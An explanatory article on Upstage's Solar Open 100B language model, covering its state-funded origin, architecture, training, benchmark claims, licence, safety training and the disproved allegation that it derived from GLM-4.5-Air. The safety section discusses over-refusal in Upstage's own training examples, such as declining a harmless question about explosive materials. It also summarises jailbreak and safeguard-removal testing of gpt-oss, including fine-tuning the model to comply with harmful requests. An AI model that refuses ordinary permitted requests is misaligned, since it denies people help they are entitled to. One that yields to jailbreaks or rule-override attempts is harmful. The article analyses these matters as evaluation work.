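# Upstage's Solar Open 100B: Model Card, Technical Report and the Dispute over Its Origin

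## The model, the state project behind it and its two documents

Solar Open 100B (Solar Open) is a large language model for Korean and English. It has about 102 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The Korean company Upstage developed it with state support and released it at the end of December 2025. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own machines. Upstage did not release the training data with the weights, but Digital Today reported that the company plans to put part of the dataset on a public portal.

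Two documents describe the model. Upstage publishes a model card with the weights on Hugging Face, the platform where most open-weight models appear. The longer document, *Solar Open Technical Report*, is a 33-page paper by Park, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026).

Digital Today reported that on 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyeon, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, publicly alleged that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko apologised after Upstage began a public verification, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The model's safety is also a public matter because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and the only restraints present in every copy are those learned in training. Park and colleagues set out a framework of 38 risk categories for that training.

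### The Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project

Solar Open was Upstage's first entry in a state competition. In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT invited teams to build foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that other companies can adapt. AI Matters reported that the ministry would pick up to five teams and narrow them to two, and that their models were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the best global models of the previous six months.

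On 4 August the ministry chose consortia led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The project aimed to develop language models with purely domestic technology, compete globally and secure digital sovereignty, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Choi (2025), in *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development*, described the selection as the official start of a strategy of technological self-sufficiency.

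The five teams were to share 200 billion won of support, most of it in kind. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* listed the data support as 10 billion won for jointly purchased datasets, 20 billion for broadcast video and 2.8 billion for each team's own data work. Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research would also receive graphics processors (GPUs), either 512 of Nvidia's B200 or 1,024 of the older H100. Only Upstage asked for help with hiring, so the state agreed to pay the salaries and research costs of researchers the company recruited abroad. Park and colleagues credit both the project's GPU track and its data track in their acknowledgements.

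Each team's model had to be its own. A company could reach the performance target sooner by further training a strong foreign open-weight model on Korean text. That would give Korea a useful product, but the most expensive part of the work would still be foreign. The ministry praised the five teams because they meant to build "from scratch", a phrase that neither newspaper's account of the selection defines. Rivals also had a stake in whether a team's model was its own, since the ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months and the first decision was due in the month of Ko's allegation.

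### Architecture

Solar Open handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Park and colleagues built their own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and trained it on text with a larger share of Korean than a typical web sample. Its vocabulary has 196,608 entries, against 151,365 for Zhipu's GLM-4.5. On a sample of Korean answers, each token covers 4.69 bytes on average, compared with 3.45 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, so Solar Open needs about a quarter fewer tokens for the same Korean text.

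Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 48 layers. Each layer contains 128 parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the top eight. An additional shared expert processes every token. As a result, only about 12 billion of the model's 102.6 billion parameters are active for each token, whereas a dense model would use all of them. This reduces computation, but all the weights must stay in memory. At two bytes each they take up about 205 gigabytes, so the model card lists a minimum of four A100 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

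Routers can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others nearly untrained. Park and colleagues tested remedies on a 10-billion-parameter prototype. Adding a small bias to the router's score for each expert balanced the later layers but left the early ones badly unbalanced. Also adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective fixed the early layers. The same prototype scored better with a shared expert than without one.

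The available hardware and schedule determined the size of the full model. The team had 480 B200 GPUs and wanted to process 20 trillion tokens within three months. Extensive engineering raised throughput from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens per second, which must be per GPU. At the higher rate, 480 GPUs need about 66 days to process the whole corpus, so the plan was feasible on paper.

Park and colleagues write that they kept the expert layout close to the "proven designs" of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5. So Upstage itself acknowledged some resemblance to Zhipu's models, though in a paper dated four days after Ko's allegation.

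### Training, stage by stage

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters. It predicts the next token of a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. Upstage pre-trained Solar Open on 19.7 trillion tokens: 13.0 trillion of general English, 3.7 trillion of mathematics and code, 1.1 trillion of general Korean, and smaller amounts of Japanese, other languages and specialist text in finance, medicine and law.

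Korean makes up only 0.8% of indexed web content, according to a figure Park and colleagues cite. Partly because of this scarcity, they used other models to generate 4.5 trillion of the training tokens. These were Solar Pro 2, an earlier Upstage model, and various open models whose licences allow such use. As training went on, the share of synthetic text rose and the filters for quality and educational value became stricter.

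| Phase | Tokens (trillions) | Korean | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| 2.A | 5.3 | 3.2% | 32.0% |
| 2.B | 2.7 | 16.4% | 36.1% |
| 2.C | 1.2 | 13.6% | 64.5% |

The plan was to train the model on noisy text first for breadth, then refine it on selected text. By phase 2.C the filters kept only the top 35% of documents by educational score. Park and colleagues also describe a phase 3 of 1.5 trillion tokens, with curated Korean material and whole code repositories. It is unclear where these tokens fit, because the four phases in the table already add up to 20 trillion.

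As evidence that the curriculum worked, the technical report compares Solar Open during training with GLM-4.5-Base, which was trained on 23 trillion tokens. Solar Open matched it on three English tests after about 11 trillion tokens and on Korean versions of them after 17.8 trillion. The report calls the comparison preliminary. The comparison does not separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the synthetic text, much of which may have been written by stronger, finished models.

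In a shorter stage called mid-training, the team continued next-token prediction on material chosen for reasoning. For each hard problem, they collected two to five different solutions from open models and combined them into one document. Park and colleagues put the total for this stage at 1.15 trillion tokens, but the percentages beside the token counts fit a total of 850 billion, the number they give for the reasoning part alone.

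The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned from examples of requests paired with good responses. To choose requests of suitable difficulty, the team trained a classifier on about 140,000 questions and answers from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-30B (by the Chinese company Alibaba) and Solar Pro 2. Capable models tend to disagree on hard questions, and the classifier learned to predict that difficulty. By Upstage's own account, then, Zhipu's model contributed to Solar Open's development, but as a source of answers rather than weights. Two simulators supplied practice in using software tools, and the first produced 161,608 examples.

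In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Many systems run the writing, the scoring and the training together, so a change to one part disturbs the rest. Upstage's method, SnapPO (Snapshot Sampling for Policy Optimization), separates them:

1. A fixed snapshot of the model generates answers, typically 8 to 16 for each prompt, and the system stores them with the probability the snapshot gave them.
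2. A separate batch job scores the answers and saves the scores. Mathematics answers get a check for correctness, code gets executed, and a reward model (a model trained to grade) judges open-ended writing.
3. The training step reads the stored answers and scores and updates the model. The updated model then becomes the snapshot for the next cycle.

By the third step, the model has changed a little from the snapshot that generated the answers, and the algorithm uses the stored probabilities to correct for the difference. Accepting slightly outdated answers let the team mix mathematics, code and safety data freely and add machines to whichever step was slow. Upstage told Digital Today that SnapPO halved the training period. Park and colleagues report near-linear scaling and faster training than with a rival framework, but they give no timings that would let a reader check the claim.

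Upstage used about 200,000 prompts in a first phase focused on reasoning. In a second phase, it worked on writing quality, Korean cultural sensitivities and safety, using pairs of answers in which one was better than the other.

### Scores, then and now

Park and colleagues compare Solar Open with GLM-4.5-Air and with gpt-oss-120b at high and medium reasoning effort. The selected scores below include gpt-oss-120b only at high effort.

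| Test | Subject | Solar Open | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KorMedMCQA | Korean medical exams | 84.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 |
| KBL | Korean law | 65.5 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
| CLIcK | Korean language and culture | 78.9 | 77.2 | 48.3 |
| KoBALT | Korean linguistics | 44.3 | 52.6 | 40.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 68.1 | 78.0 | 75.8 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 84.3 | 91.7 | 82.7 |
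| LiveCodeBench | programming | 74.2 | 89.9 | 71.9 |
| Tau² Retail | customer-service tasks with tools | 59.3 | 76.5 | 71.9 |

Across the full tables, Solar Open beats gpt-oss-120b at high effort on 8 of 13 Korean tests but only 2 of 17 English ones. It beats GLM-4.5-Air on 12 of the Korean tests and 11 of the English ones. The results therefore make a good case for the model, but only on Korean knowledge.

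The results call for some caution because Upstage ran the comparison and wrote some of the tests. The tables mark four Korean tests as in-house: a finance test, two translated sets of competition problems and a translated preference test. The text describes a fifth, on following instructions, as in-house too. On KMMLU, a broad test of Korean knowledge, Park and colleagues claim a lead of 2.7 points over gpt-oss-120b at high effort, but their table shows a lead of 0.3 at that setting and 2.7 at medium effort. The company also told Digital Today that Solar Open outscored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in Korean, English and Japanese, but the report's results contain neither a DeepSeek column nor a Japanese test.

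Upstage released a successor, Solar Open 2, in July 2026. It has 250 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active. Upstage's model card, *Solar Open 2*, reports scores of 86.3 on GPQA-Diamond and 70.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 66.2 and 15.4 for Solar Open. The gap is smaller on Korean medical exams, where the newer model scores 93.0 and the older one 84.4. Upstage first reported a GPQA-Diamond score of 68.1 for Solar Open and doesn't explain the lower figure. At the start of training, 2.3% of Solar Open 2's weights came from Solar Open rather than from random numbers.

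### The card, its versions and the licence

The card contains much less information than the report. It gives the specifications, the licence, the score tables and instructions for running the model, but has no section on safety, intended uses or limitations. It also does not mention the 38 risk categories or that models generated nearly a quarter of the pre-training text.

The model card changed several times around the release. The earliest version, Upstage's *Solar Open* (2025) of 25 December, already listed 102.6 billion parameters, 19.7 trillion tokens and a "Solar-Apache License 2.0". On 30 December Upstage was still promising scores, sample code and a public API for the next day. By 4 January it had posted the weights and instructions for running the model, but the scores were still marked "TBA". Outsiders examining the model in the first days of the dispute therefore had the weights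 but very little documentation.

The 17 January version of Upstage's model card, *Solar Open*, has the full score tables and a link to the report. A Hugging Face employee had proposed pointing the link to the paper's public page and adding the full list of authors, and Upstage accepted the edit. In June 2026 the card had the same scores and a link to a compressed version of the model for smaller machines.

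By mid-January the licence also had a new name, the Upstage Solar License. The card gives no reason for the change. A likely reason is that the Apache Software Foundation, which publishes the Apache License 2.0, does not allow its name in the title of a modified licence. Moming Duan quoted this rule in a mailing-list thread about another company, *Dify "Open Source" License* (2025). The new licence opens with a statement that it is not affiliated with the foundation.

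Upstage (2026) kept the substance of the Apache terms. Users may run, modify and sell the model without paying, provided they pass on the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. Upstage added conditions for anyone who distributes an AI model "created, trained, fine-tuned, or otherwise improved" with Solar Open. That model's name must begin with "Solar", related websites or documentation must display "Built with Solar", and a copy of the licence must accompany the model. These added conditions apply only to the weights; the code files stay under the ordinary Apache licence.

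That definition of a derivative model is broad. Upstage states on the model card for Solar Open 2, which uses the same licence, that the definition includes distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The allegation against Solar Open was narrower because it concerned the reuse of weights.

Readers depend on the report for details of the training, but it contradicts itself on the point it emphasizes most. Section 7 describes the 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens as Korean when explaining the Korean scores, while section 3 lists only 1.1 trillion tokens of general Korean text. The phase figures support section 3. Multiplied out, they give about 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens in all languages and about 1.1 trillion Korean tokens, natural and synthetic together. Adding the curated Korean text of phase 3 and half of mid-training brings the Korean total to only about 2.2 trillion.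 Most of the synthetic text must therefore have been in other languages, presumably English, and the report does not state how much was Korean.

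## What the report says about safety and what it does not measure

The *Solar Open Technical Report* covers safety in one short section, a line in its account of reinforcement learning, and three sample answers in an appendix. Upstage divided harmful and sensitive requests into 38 risk categories and chose a response strategy for each "based on risk assessment". Neither the risk assessment nor the full list of categories is public.

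Park and colleagues name fifteen areas that the categories span:

- child safety, sexually explicit content, psychological harm and emotional manipulation
- violence and hate speech, weapons and illegal goods, critical infrastructure
- privacy violations, surveillance, fraud and platform abuse
- misinformation and political manipulation
- unregulated professional advice
- illegal activities

These areas overlap, since fraud and the sale of weapons are usually illegal activities too. Some are broad enough to contain several categories, so biological weapons could have their own category or fall under weapons and illegal goods. An outsider therefore can't check the framework for gaps, and a company that fine-tunes Solar Open can't test each category to see whether its changes weakened the model's safety training.

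### Two response strategies

Upstage calls its first strategy "refuse with redirection". The model uses it for requests that break the safety guidelines "with clear harmful intent", such as help with bomb-making, hacking or fraud. It declines and explains the risks, and in the sample answers it also offers a safe, related topic.

"Safe completion" is for sensitive subjects where refusing could itself do harm. Park and colleagues' main example is self-harm and suicide. A person at risk who gets a bare refusal may stop looking for help, so the model should respond supportively, point to crisis lines and professional services, and leave out anything that could serve as instructions.

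Upstage also applies safe completion to political controversies and unregulated professional advice, where the model should give balanced, educational information. The reasoning about people at risk applies poorly to these subjects, since someone who gets no answer about a political dispute is usually only less informed. Safe completion therefore covers two rather different behaviours, and a single score would be of little use without separate results for each.

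### The same phrase at OpenAI

Both labels had appeared about five months earlier in a paper from OpenAI. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) taught a model to choose among a direct answer, a safe-completion, and a refusal with redirection. Park and colleagues do not cite the paper and use "safe completion" in a different sense.

OpenAI had a problem because models often can't determine what a user intends. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered the neutrally worded request in full but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases, so they switched to judging safety by the content of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

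In the reinforcement learning stage, one grader scores an answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product, *h* × *s*. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer might have *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives might get 0.6. The reward therefore encourages the model to help as far as the policy allows and discourages it from going further.

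In OpenAI's safe-completion response mode, a model gives general guidance without operational detail on content that OpenAI's policy restricts but does not forbid. The typical case is a dual-use question in biology or computer security, whereas Upstage's is a person in distress. Upstage also keeps harmful intent as the condition for refusal, the kind of test that Yuan and colleagues found brittle. OpenAI's policy still takes intent into account, in that a model should decline when a user announces a plan to hurt someone.

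The meaning of "safe completions" has not settled since. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering a model's answers while it runs, uses the term for responses that keep the refusal and add an explanation and alternatives. By that definition, Upstage's refusals with redirection are safe completions.

OpenAI's version has experimental support. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and showed human reviewers pairs of answers without naming the models. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These results cannot be applied to Solar Open, because Upstage does not report using the same reward or running a similar experiment.

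### Three Korean examples

The appendix gives three requests in Korean with the model answers Upstage prepared for training. These examples are the best available evidence of how the company distinguishes between its strategies.

| Request | Purpose the user states | Does the answer supply what the user asked for? | Upstage's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials most common in bombs | none | no | refuse with redirection |
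| How to get into government financial institutions | investigative journalism | no | refuse with redirection |
| A story in which self-harm solves a character's problems | fiction | no | safe completion |

The question about explosives is one short sentence. A student, a novelist or someone who has just watched the news could ask it, and nothing in it shows harmful intent. The answer still declines, warns of criminal penalties and a possible link to terrorism, and recommends university courses in chemistry and laboratory safety. It then advises the user to report anything suspicious to the police and repeats the refusal. Upstage seems to have judged the question by its subject, despite its own definition. That may be a reasonable policy for explosives, but it also leads to over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests.

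In the second example, the user claims to be a journalist examining the security of government financial institutions. The user mentions the thrill of uncovering secrets and the authorities' tacit cooperation, then asks how to gain access. The answer describes this as illegal and offers to discuss risk management, security standards and ethical hacking, in which a system's owner authorises the search for weaknesses. The stated purpose is good, so "clear harmful intent" is again a poor description. The refusal makes more sense under OpenAI's test, because working instructions would be as useful to a thief as to a reporter.

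Of the three examples, the one on self-harm fits its label least well. The answer does not provide the story the user requested, on the grounds that presenting self-harm as a solution could be dangerous. Instead, it suggests a plot in which the character confides in a friend or counsellor, and it gives phone numbers for two Korean counselling services. In form this is a refusal with redirection, but it differs from the other two in its gentler tone and its concern for the user, who may be asking about more than fiction.

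All three answers in the appendix withhold what the user asked for, so none shows a partial answer. The appendix also has no examples on politics or on medical or legal advice, where safe completion should mean answering the question. Anyone grading Solar Open against Upstage's policy would have to guess what a good answer looks like in those areas.

### How Upstage trained the behaviour

Safety training began during supervised fine-tuning. If all the safety examples are refusals, a model can learn to refuse requests just because they contain alarming words, so Park and colleagues added requests that look dangerous but are acceptable in context, such as educational discussion of historical atrocities and questions from medical research.

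Upstage took such requests from the training part of WildGuardMix, a dataset that Seungju Han and colleagues built for *WildGuard* (2024), a tool that detects harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. Upstage sampled the dataset's "adversarial" harmless prompts, whose wording imitates attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It did not use the simpler harmless prompts, such as a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab, which resembles an invasion of privacy but is harmless because Ahab is a character in *Moby-Dick*. Upstage then wrote new answers to the sampled prompts that followed its own safety policy.

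WildGuardMix's prompts are in English, and Park and colleagues do not mention translating them. This matters for a Korean model because which harmless requests sound alarming varies by language and country. Park and colleagues write that the data reduced false positives while "maintaining robust protection against genuine risks", but they report no measurement of either.

Safety came up again in the second phase of reinforcement learning, after the one on reasoning. To train on the pairs of better and worse answers, Upstage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Training minimises this loss:

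$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]
$$

- *x* is a request, *y*<sub>w</sub> the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. 𝒟 is the set of such triples, and 𝔼 denotes the average over them.
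- π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*.
- π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability under a frozen reference model. For Solar Open this was presumably the model as the reasoning phase left it.
- Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since the phase began.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.
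- β controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

Before training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1 the loss falls only to 0.63, so training still pushes the model strongly away from the reference. With β = 0.5 it falls to 0.41, and the push weakens sooner. Upstage relied on this tie to the reference, and mixed in some of the earlier reasoning data, to preserve the reasoning skills learned in the first phase. It did not publish its value of β.

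For the question about explosives, the preferred answer might be the refusal in the appendix, and the rejected answer might be one that names materials. For a harmless question about a historical massacre, the preferred answer would be informative and the rejected one would be a refusal. The pairs can therefore train the model to refuse some requests and answer others, and the balance between these two kinds of pairs largely determines how cautious the model becomes.

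The safety data in this phase covered all 38 categories, with "dedicated rewards" for appropriate refusals and safe completions. Park and colleagues don't explain how they turned the rewards into preference pairs. The obvious way is to generate several answers, score them, and pair a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one. Upstage ran DPO iteratively, so the updated model could supply new answers for the next round. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes a simpler procedure with a single fixed dataset and human labels.

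Standard DPO records which answer in a pair was preferred but not by how much, so a rejected answer with a minor lapse counts the same as one with a dangerous recipe. OpenAI's method keeps that difference by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score. Upstage may have made up for the lost information in how it chose pairs, but its description is too brief to tell.

### What Upstage left unmeasured

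None of the 30 benchmarks that Upstage ran on Solar Open tests safety. Neither the technical report nor the model card gives figures for how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, or how often jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat its safeguards) succeed. Neither document reports a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

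Park and colleagues also do not state how much safety data they used, although they give the exact number of tool-use samples. The safety examples involve no tools, so they do not show how Solar Open behaves when a web page or document it reads through a tool contains hostile instructions.

Upstage tested Solar Open against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on all 30 benchmarks, which makes that model's safety results a natural comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the share of answers that an automated grader did not find unsafe. On standard requests for forbidden content, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.967 and 1.000, depending on the category. On a harder set with longer, more realistic conversations, it scored between 0.692 and 0.967, and its lowest score was for advice on non-violent crime. On known jailbreaks, it scored at least 0.979 in every category.

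OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, but they include unflattering results. In one test, a user tries to make the model break a rule set by the system's operator. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time, against 92% for o4-mini, a model OpenAI did not release openly. A business building on gpt-oss can plan for that weakness, but Upstage's customers have no comparable figure.

OpenAI also tested what happens when someone deliberately removes the safeguards, a realistic concern for any open-weight model. It trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further on biology and computer security. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both fields. Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) submitted 22 recommendations on the method, and OpenAI acted on 11.

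OpenAI also filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pre-training data. Park and colleagues mention no filter for hazardous knowledge. Solar Open probably added little to what open models could already do in January 2026. It scored ten points below gpt-oss-120b on graduate-level science, and gpt-oss had been public since the previous August. But this evidence is indirect, because a general science exam doesn't test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

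OpenAI has far more staff and money than Upstage, so Korean developers offer a fairer comparison. LG AI Research led another of the five teams in the state project and made safety one of eight headline categories in its results. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on a test called KGC-Safety:

| Model | KGC-Safety score |
|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 92.5 |
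| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.2 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 58.0 |

LG's report ranks LG's own model first, so the ranking deserves some caution. The spread is still informative because DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, both strong general models, score about 20 to 30 points below the leaders. Solar Open's results in law or medicine therefore don't show how safe it is.

Other Korean companies have also published safety work. KT (2025), a telecommunications company, released its risk taxonomy, assessment methods and results. LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* describes a taxonomy with Korean additions and reports that reviews of about 60 projects in 2025 identified 219 potential risks. In August 2026 Kakao published safety results for two small open models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety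 Evaluation*.

Kakao used AssurAI, a Korean-language safety benchmark that appeared in November 2025, about a month before Solar Open. Upstage therefore had a suitable Korean test available while preparing its report, but little time to run it. Anyone with enough hardware can still run it on the public weights. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a newer benchmark for Korean cultural risks, suits Solar Open less well because it tests models that handle images as well as text. It describes its risk categories, and Upstage could have described its own without running any test.

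Upstage disclosed only a little more about safety with the successor model. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teacher models, including one for safety and one for abstention, which normally means not answering when a model lacks a reliable answer. The new model wrote its own responses, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of the teacher for that subject.

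The only safety result in that report comes from a blind comparison with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Overall, the judges preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 26.6%. Upstage lists safety among the aspects with the widest margins and attributes the safety margin to Korean norms about which requests are harmful. The explanation is plausible, but a preference for one answer over another doesn't show that either was safe. The report gives no rates of refusal, over-refusal or successful jailbreaks, and Upstage again left safety out of the model card.

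### Training compute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places additional safety duties on developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations of training computation, a threshold set in the Act's enforcement decree. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and maintain a system for responding to safety incidents.

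Upstage did not publish a total for Solar Open, but a common rule of thumb gives an estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. With 12 billion active parameters and 19.7 trillion pre-training tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (19.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about one seventieth of the threshold. Mid-training adds roughly 6%. Upstage gives too little detail to estimate the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it would have to be dozens of times that of pre-training to close the gap. Even if all 102.6 billion parameters counted as active, pre-training would take only 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The same rule puts Solar Open 2 at about 1.1 × 10²⁴, slightly below its predecessor, because Upstage trained the larger model on fewer tokens.

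## Evidence from the weights: does Solar Open derive from GLM-4.5-Air?

Ko Seok-hyeon made his allegation in a LinkedIn post and a GitHub report. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* quoted his complaint that Upstage had submitted what looked like a fine-tuned copy of a Chinese model to a taxpayer-funded project. If he is right, Upstage took the finished weights of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air and trained them a little further instead of starting from random numbers, so traces of those weights should remain in Solar Open. Anyone can look for these traces because both companies publish their weights.

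Ko looked in the LayerNorm weights. Inside both models a list of 4,096 numbers represents each token, and every layer rescales that list twice, once before the attention step (which mixes in information from other tokens) and once before the experts. Both models use a variant called RMSNorm:

$$
y_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}, \qquad d = 4096
$$

Here *x* is the incoming list, *y* is the rescaled list, and the γ values are the LayerNorm weights. These weights typically start at 1, and training raises or lowers each one separately. They are easy to compare because they form short lists of the same length in both models.

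### The claim and its two figures

Accounts of Ko's evidence give two different similarity figures, 96.8% and 0.99. The Asia Business Daily reported a similarity of 96.8% "in certain sections". Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* and KoreaTechDesk identify this figure as the cosine similarity of the LayerNorm weights. Ko's company, Sionic AI, later gave the original figure as 0.99 in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a re-analysis posted to its GitHub repository solar-vs-glm.

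Ko deleted his report, and none of these accounts lists the layers behind the 96.8%. The two numbers are compatible, though. In the re-analysis, the cosine similarity of matching layers runs from 0.94 to 0.99, so 0.99 fits the most similar layers and 96.8% could be an average over a selection. Both are cosine similarities of the same kind of weights, and the argument built on them is the same:

1. The LayerNorm weights of Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to 0.99.
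2. Models trained independently of each other do not have LayerNorm weights that similar.
3. Therefore one model derives from the other, and since GLM-4.5-Air came out first, Solar Open is the derivative.

The measurement was roughly right, but Ko needed to check the claim about independent models on pairs of models known to be unrelated.

### Why unrelated models score so high

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way:

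$$
\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}
$$

Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's own mean, written ā and b̄:

$$
r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}
$$

Multiplying the entries of *a* = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0) and *b* = (1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1) in pairs and adding the products gives 4.00. The squares in each list add up to 4.02, so the cosine similarity is 4.00/4.02, or 0.995. Subtracting each list's mean leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, −0.1, 0, 0.1). Wherever one list differs from its mean, the other doesn't, so the correlation is exactly 0.

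The lists score 0.995 only because all their entries are positive and close to 1. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive too, and within a layer they cluster around a shared level. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *v* be a list's standard deviation divided by its mean. Then

$$
\cos(a,b) = \frac{1 + r\,v_a v_b}{\sqrt{1+v_a^2}\,\sqrt{1+v_b^2}}
$$

If two lists each vary by 20% around their means, their cosine similarity is 0.96 when their patterns are unrelated (*r* = 0), 1 when they are identical, and 0.92 when they are perfectly opposite. Two unrelated lists that each varied by about 18% around their means would produce Ko's 96.8%. Sionic AI gives an example of two lists with a cosine similarity of 0.96 but a correlation of −0.60, meaning that one tends to be low where the other is high.

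Upstage recalculated the comparison using Pearson correlation and presented the result at its public session on 2 January, where it called the reported similarity a statistical illusion. Digital Today reported that Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at Kakao, had also posted that Solar Open did not derive from GLM-4.5-Air. Lim Sung-bin, a statistics professor at Korea University, told the press that cosine similarity alone cannot determine plagiarism, according to KoreaTechDesk.

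Another developer had run a shuffle test, which Sionic AI lists among its references. The test puts one model's LayerNorm weights in random order and computes the cosine similarity again. Shuffling would sharply lower the score if it came from matching values in matching positions, but would barely change it if it came from the shared positive level.

### Sionic AI's re-analysis

The fullest published comparison comes from Sionic AI, the accuser's company. Sionic AI had an interest in defending the original claim, so its decision to withdraw that claim is stronger evidence than Upstage's denial.

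Sionic AI calculated both measures for Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air and then for pairs whose relationship it already knew. INTELLECT-3, a model from the company Prime Intellect, is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air and shows what derivation looks like. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE also has 4,096 hidden dimensions but no known connection to either model. These are the results for the LayerNorm weights before attention:

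| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The weights before the experts gave almost the same numbers. By Ko's original reasoning, both Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air would have to be related to Microsoft's Phi. The 0.99 for the Phi pairs seems to describe the best-matching layer, while the 0.95 is an average, so Phi is not necessarily closer to Solar Open than GLM-4.5-Air is. But Phi is close enough to show that a high cosine similarity is normal.

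Chance would also produce a correlation of about 0.01. The correlation between two unrelated lists of *d* numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.016 for 4,096 numbers.

Comparing only layers with the same number could miss a copy if someone had inserted or removed layers, and Solar Open has two more layers than Sionic AI lists for GLM-4.5-Air. The company therefore compared all 2,209 pairings of 47 layers from each model. A copy with shifted layers would have produced a diagonal line of high correlations, but none appeared. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for matched layers and 0.940 for mismatched layers, and the average correlations were 0.013 and 0.011.

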